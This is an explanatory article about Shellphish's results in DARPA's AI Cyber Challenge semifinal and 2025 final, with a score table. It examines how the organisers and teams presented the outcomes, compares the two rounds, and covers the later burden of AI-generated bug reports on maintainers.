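Shellphish finished in the top seven, but its rank is unknown. DARPA's announcement listed the finalists alphabetically, without scores. Trail of Bits wrote afterwards that it did not know the exact final scores.

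Theori says it came first, with the most classes of bug and the most "achievements", which were badges on the public leaderboard at DEF CON for being first to discover or patch a flaw. Trail of Bits reports being first to patch six bugs and first to discover three, and Team Atlanta had five badges for discoveries and one for a patch. Shellphish should have had at least one badge, since it was the only system to patch one of the flaws and therefore the first.

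Badges for finding flaws first are a poor guide to the score, because a system earned the same points whether it found a flaw first or tenth. The leaderboard of firsts also didn't show a team's wrong submissions. Theori's lead in flaw classes is better evidence, since the scoring formula rewarded variety. Theori may well have had the highest score, but it does not report its score.

lkmidas writes that 42-b3yond-6ug "did win" the semifinal. This does not conflict with Theori's claim, because the same post refers to "7 winning teams". ASU News uses the word in the same way when it describes Shellphish's members cheering the announcement that they had won.

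## How was the result received, and how does it look now?

DARPA's announcement presented the semifinal as evidence that AI systems are, in the words of programme manager Andrew Carney, "capable of not only identifying but also patching vulnerabilities". The teams' 15 patches support this claim. But the announcement left out the number of seeded flaws, 59, so readers in August 2024 could not tell that the teams had missed most of them. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers’ Almanack*, a review of the convention for policymakers, pointed out that DARPA had not disclosed this number, yet the Almanack's headline said that the contest "proves" AI can find and help fix vulnerabilities.

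In The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition*, Carney said he could already think of at least two US agencies that might use parts of the systems. He and Omkhar Arasaratnam, general manager of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), both said that AI-led repair was not far off. They pointed to the real bug in SQLite3, a single crash found by only one of about 40 systems.

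Arasaratnam hoped for systems that would fix flaws "with minimal toil for maintainers", the people who look after open-source projects. Diecks (2024), in *AIxCC Semifinals at DEF CON Showcase AI’s Potential*, used the same phrase about the 15 patches. Both worked for OpenSSF, which advised DARPA on the challenges, so neither was an outside judge. DARPA's totals are not enough to show whether the toil would be minimal, because they leave out the teams' inaccurate submissions, and maintainers must deal with wrong reports too.

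Some of the 15 patches may also have needed more work. Zhang and colleagues later tested two simpler AI patching tools on the flaws from the 2025 final. Experts reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 38% of one tool's and 46% of the other's. The semifinal's hidden tests may have caught more bad patches than those checks did, but any test can miss a subtle change in how a program behaves.

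### What Shellphish said

Yan Shoshitaishvili told ASU News that ARTIPHISHELL was "a giant leap" towards people working alongside AI to keep software safe. Too little is public about Shellphish's result to confirm or refute this.

Aravind Machiry, a Purdue University professor on the team, said more narrowly in the university's announcement that qualifying showed language models can handle common security tasks. This is fair for patching, since ARTIPHISHELL had a language model write its repairs, but less certain for finding flaws, where the model's role is unknown. Antonio Bianchi, who traced many of the system's ideas to older DARPA programmes, gave language models less credit.

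Adam Doupé told ASU News that consultants hired to audit a company's software fix what they find and move on, and nobody tests the system the following week. An automatic system, he argued, could run again after every change. The semifinal was a reasonable trial of this idea, because systems had to check recent changes quickly and cheaply. Even together, the systems found little more than a third of the seeded flaws, so in 2024 a single one might have been a useful addition to an audit but could not have replaced it.

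### Sceptics and maintainers

Wheeler (2024), in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, called the contest "a promising approach" and disclosed working for OpenSSF and supporting DARPA on the contest. A day later, Alfredo Ortega replied on the oss-security list that almost six months earlier he had found a real flaw, a memory overflow in the kernel of the OpenBSD operating system. He had used Mistral-Medium, a commercial language model, and a simple tool he had released as open source.

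Finding a real flaw with a language model was therefore not new in August 2024. But systems in the semifinal had to find, prove and patch flaws without help, and Ortega's message does not mention a patch. Wheeler took the reply as further evidence that language models can find some vulnerabilities, and added that fixing even some flaws automatically would be a big win, "especially if false reports are rare".

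The Almanack questioned AIxCC's approach, comparing it with TRACTOR, a DARPA programme to translate C code automatically into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. AIxCC's systems remove flaws one at a time, while a successful translation would remove whole classes of them. Translating C would not have helped with the four Java patches, however, and C programs will need repairs until someone translates them.

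Of the five projects' maintainers, only SQLite's are known to have responded publicly in 2024. They fixed the crash within about 28 hours of the AIxCC Reporting post. The Almanack called the bug a "zero-day vulnerability", meaning a flaw the software's developers did not yet know about, but SQLite's release notes listed the fix as "improved robustness".

### Fifth in the 2025 final

In August 2025 Shellphish came fifth of the seven finalists, outside the three prizes. Carney's slides break down the scores:

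| Team | Proofs | Patches | Alerts | Bundles | Correct submissions | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | 91% | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 89% | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | 44% | 210.7 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | 54% | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 95% | 135.9 |
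| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 89% | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 43% | 9.6 |

Teams earned alert points for judging whether a warning from a code-checking tool was real. A bundle linked proofs, patches or alerts that concerned the same flaw. The totals are slightly lower than the sums of the columns because DARPA deducted points for inaccuracy.

Shellphish had the most accurate system in the final, and Zhang and colleagues found no incorrect patches among its submissions, but it submitted too few. Each patch was worth at most six points, so Shellphish needed at least ten to earn its 54.3 patch points. Trail of Bits earned nearly twice as many patch points with 19 patches. Shellphish's accuracy could not make up the difference because the final's rules penalized errors lightly. The fourth-placed team lost 13.5 points for its errors and still beat Shellphish by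 18.

Most of the points separating Shellphish from a prize were on Java programs. Before deductions, Shellphish scored 97.6 points on C programs, close to third-placed Theori's 104.4. On Java programs it scored 38.3 to Theori's 106.3.

Unreliable engineering was part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues credit Shellphish with the widest range of techniques of any finalist, but say reliability problems kept much of that work from earning points. Shellphish's post-mortem lists several faults, including a misconfigured language-model budget. Spending figures from Trail of Bits (2025) fit that account: Shellphish spent $2,900 of its $50,000 model allowance, while Trail of Bits spent $21,100 and Team Atlanta $29,400. The figures alone cannot show how many points Shellphish lost because of the misconfigured budget.

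Caution may also have played a part. ARTIPHISHELL fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to look for remaining failures. It also waited at least an hour before submitting patches, to choose the smallest set that covered every failing input it had found. These steps helped it avoid wrong and duplicate patches, but patches lost value with time.

Shellphish's universities described the result generously. UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens* placed ARTIPHISHELL "among the top 5" systems in the world. The ACTION AI Institute, which is based at the university, did not mention the ranking in its announcement. The institute said the finalists' systems found and patched a vulnerability for about $152 on average, but in Carney's slides that is the average cost of any successful task, including judging a single alert. The institute also announced that a start-up would turn ARTIPHISHELL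 into a commercial product.

### Why the two rounds are hard to compare

Together, the finalists found 54 of 70 seeded flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal. The average time to a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. The systems had probably improved after a year of work, three practice rounds and the release of stronger models. But the contest had changed too. Team Atlanta's paper *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes the formats as substantially different, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better systems.

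Only one of the semifinal's five projects, Apache Tika, is among the 24 that Zhang and colleagues list for the final's scored challenges. According to lkmidas, the organisers dropped the Linux kernel, where only one team had found a flaw. Dropping it would have raised the success rate even if the teams' systems had not improved. DARPA has not published the number of kernel flaws in the semifinal, but if there were 15 and the teams found one, they found 21 of the other 44 flaws, or 48%.

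Budgets also grew. The semifinal allowed each team $100 of model use per project. In the final, each team had $50,000 for model use across 53 challenges, or about $940 per challenge, plus $85,000 for computing. Shellphish spent about $55 per challenge on model use, less than the semifinal had allowed per project.

The rule change affected patching most. Systems no longer had to prove a flaw before patching it. The new rules also gave more credit for early submissions, which may partly explain the drop in patching time.

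On the other hand, the final's percentages combine the results of only seven systems, compared with about 40 in the semifinal, so there were fewer chances that at least one would find a given flaw.

The final's flaws may also have been easier, though no one has measured the semifinal's in the same way. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, looked at the flaws planted in curl for the final and called them "rather straight forward" in *AIxCC curl details* (2025). He said future contests should be harder, but noted that he had not looked closely at other projects. He suspected that the teams' real difficulty was the large number of other possible bugs their tools reported.

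Zhang and colleagues' tests partly support him. They ran ordinary fuzzing on the final's scored challenges for up to six hours per harness and found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only four of the 23 in Java. The organisers had deliberately made some flaws easy to find, to test patching instead. Even so, all the finalists missed two of the six curl flaws, which required inputs to pass through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably throughout.

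### Real flaws after the contest

The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues count 25. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that specialists working for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund later confirmed 27 issues. They checked each one before contacting a project's maintainers, and some turned out not to be security problems. For example, the Apache POI project, which makes a Java library for office documents, warns users to expect any type of error when the library processes a file, so an input that merely causes an error does not count as a vulnerability there.

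Few projects have specialists to filter reports for them. In *Forum split*, SQLite's creator, Hipp (2026), announced on 17 May 2026 a separate forum for bug reports from AI agents, fuzzers and similar tools. SQLite's *About This Forum* explains that ordinary users should not have to sort through an "avalanche of AI-generated bug reports", many of low quality. SQLite does not link these reports to AIxCC systems, but its experience is far from the "minimal toil" that OpenSSF had hoped for.

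The tools have become simpler to use. OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* compares ordinary fuzzing with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 304 flaws. The fuzzers found 80, and Claude Code found 74 of those 80 with only basic instructions and a model budget of $30 per trial.

By 2026 people were using AI to find flaws in the semifinal's projects beyond those planted for the contest. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026) describes an nginx flaw that the security company's staff found in February with Anthropic's Claude. They reported it on 10 March to F5, the company behind nginx, which released a fix on 24 March. The same day, an AI tool that monitors code changes read the fix and produced an input that crashed unpatched versions. According to Woeste, 42-b3yond-6ug has found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components with an expanded version of its contest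 system.
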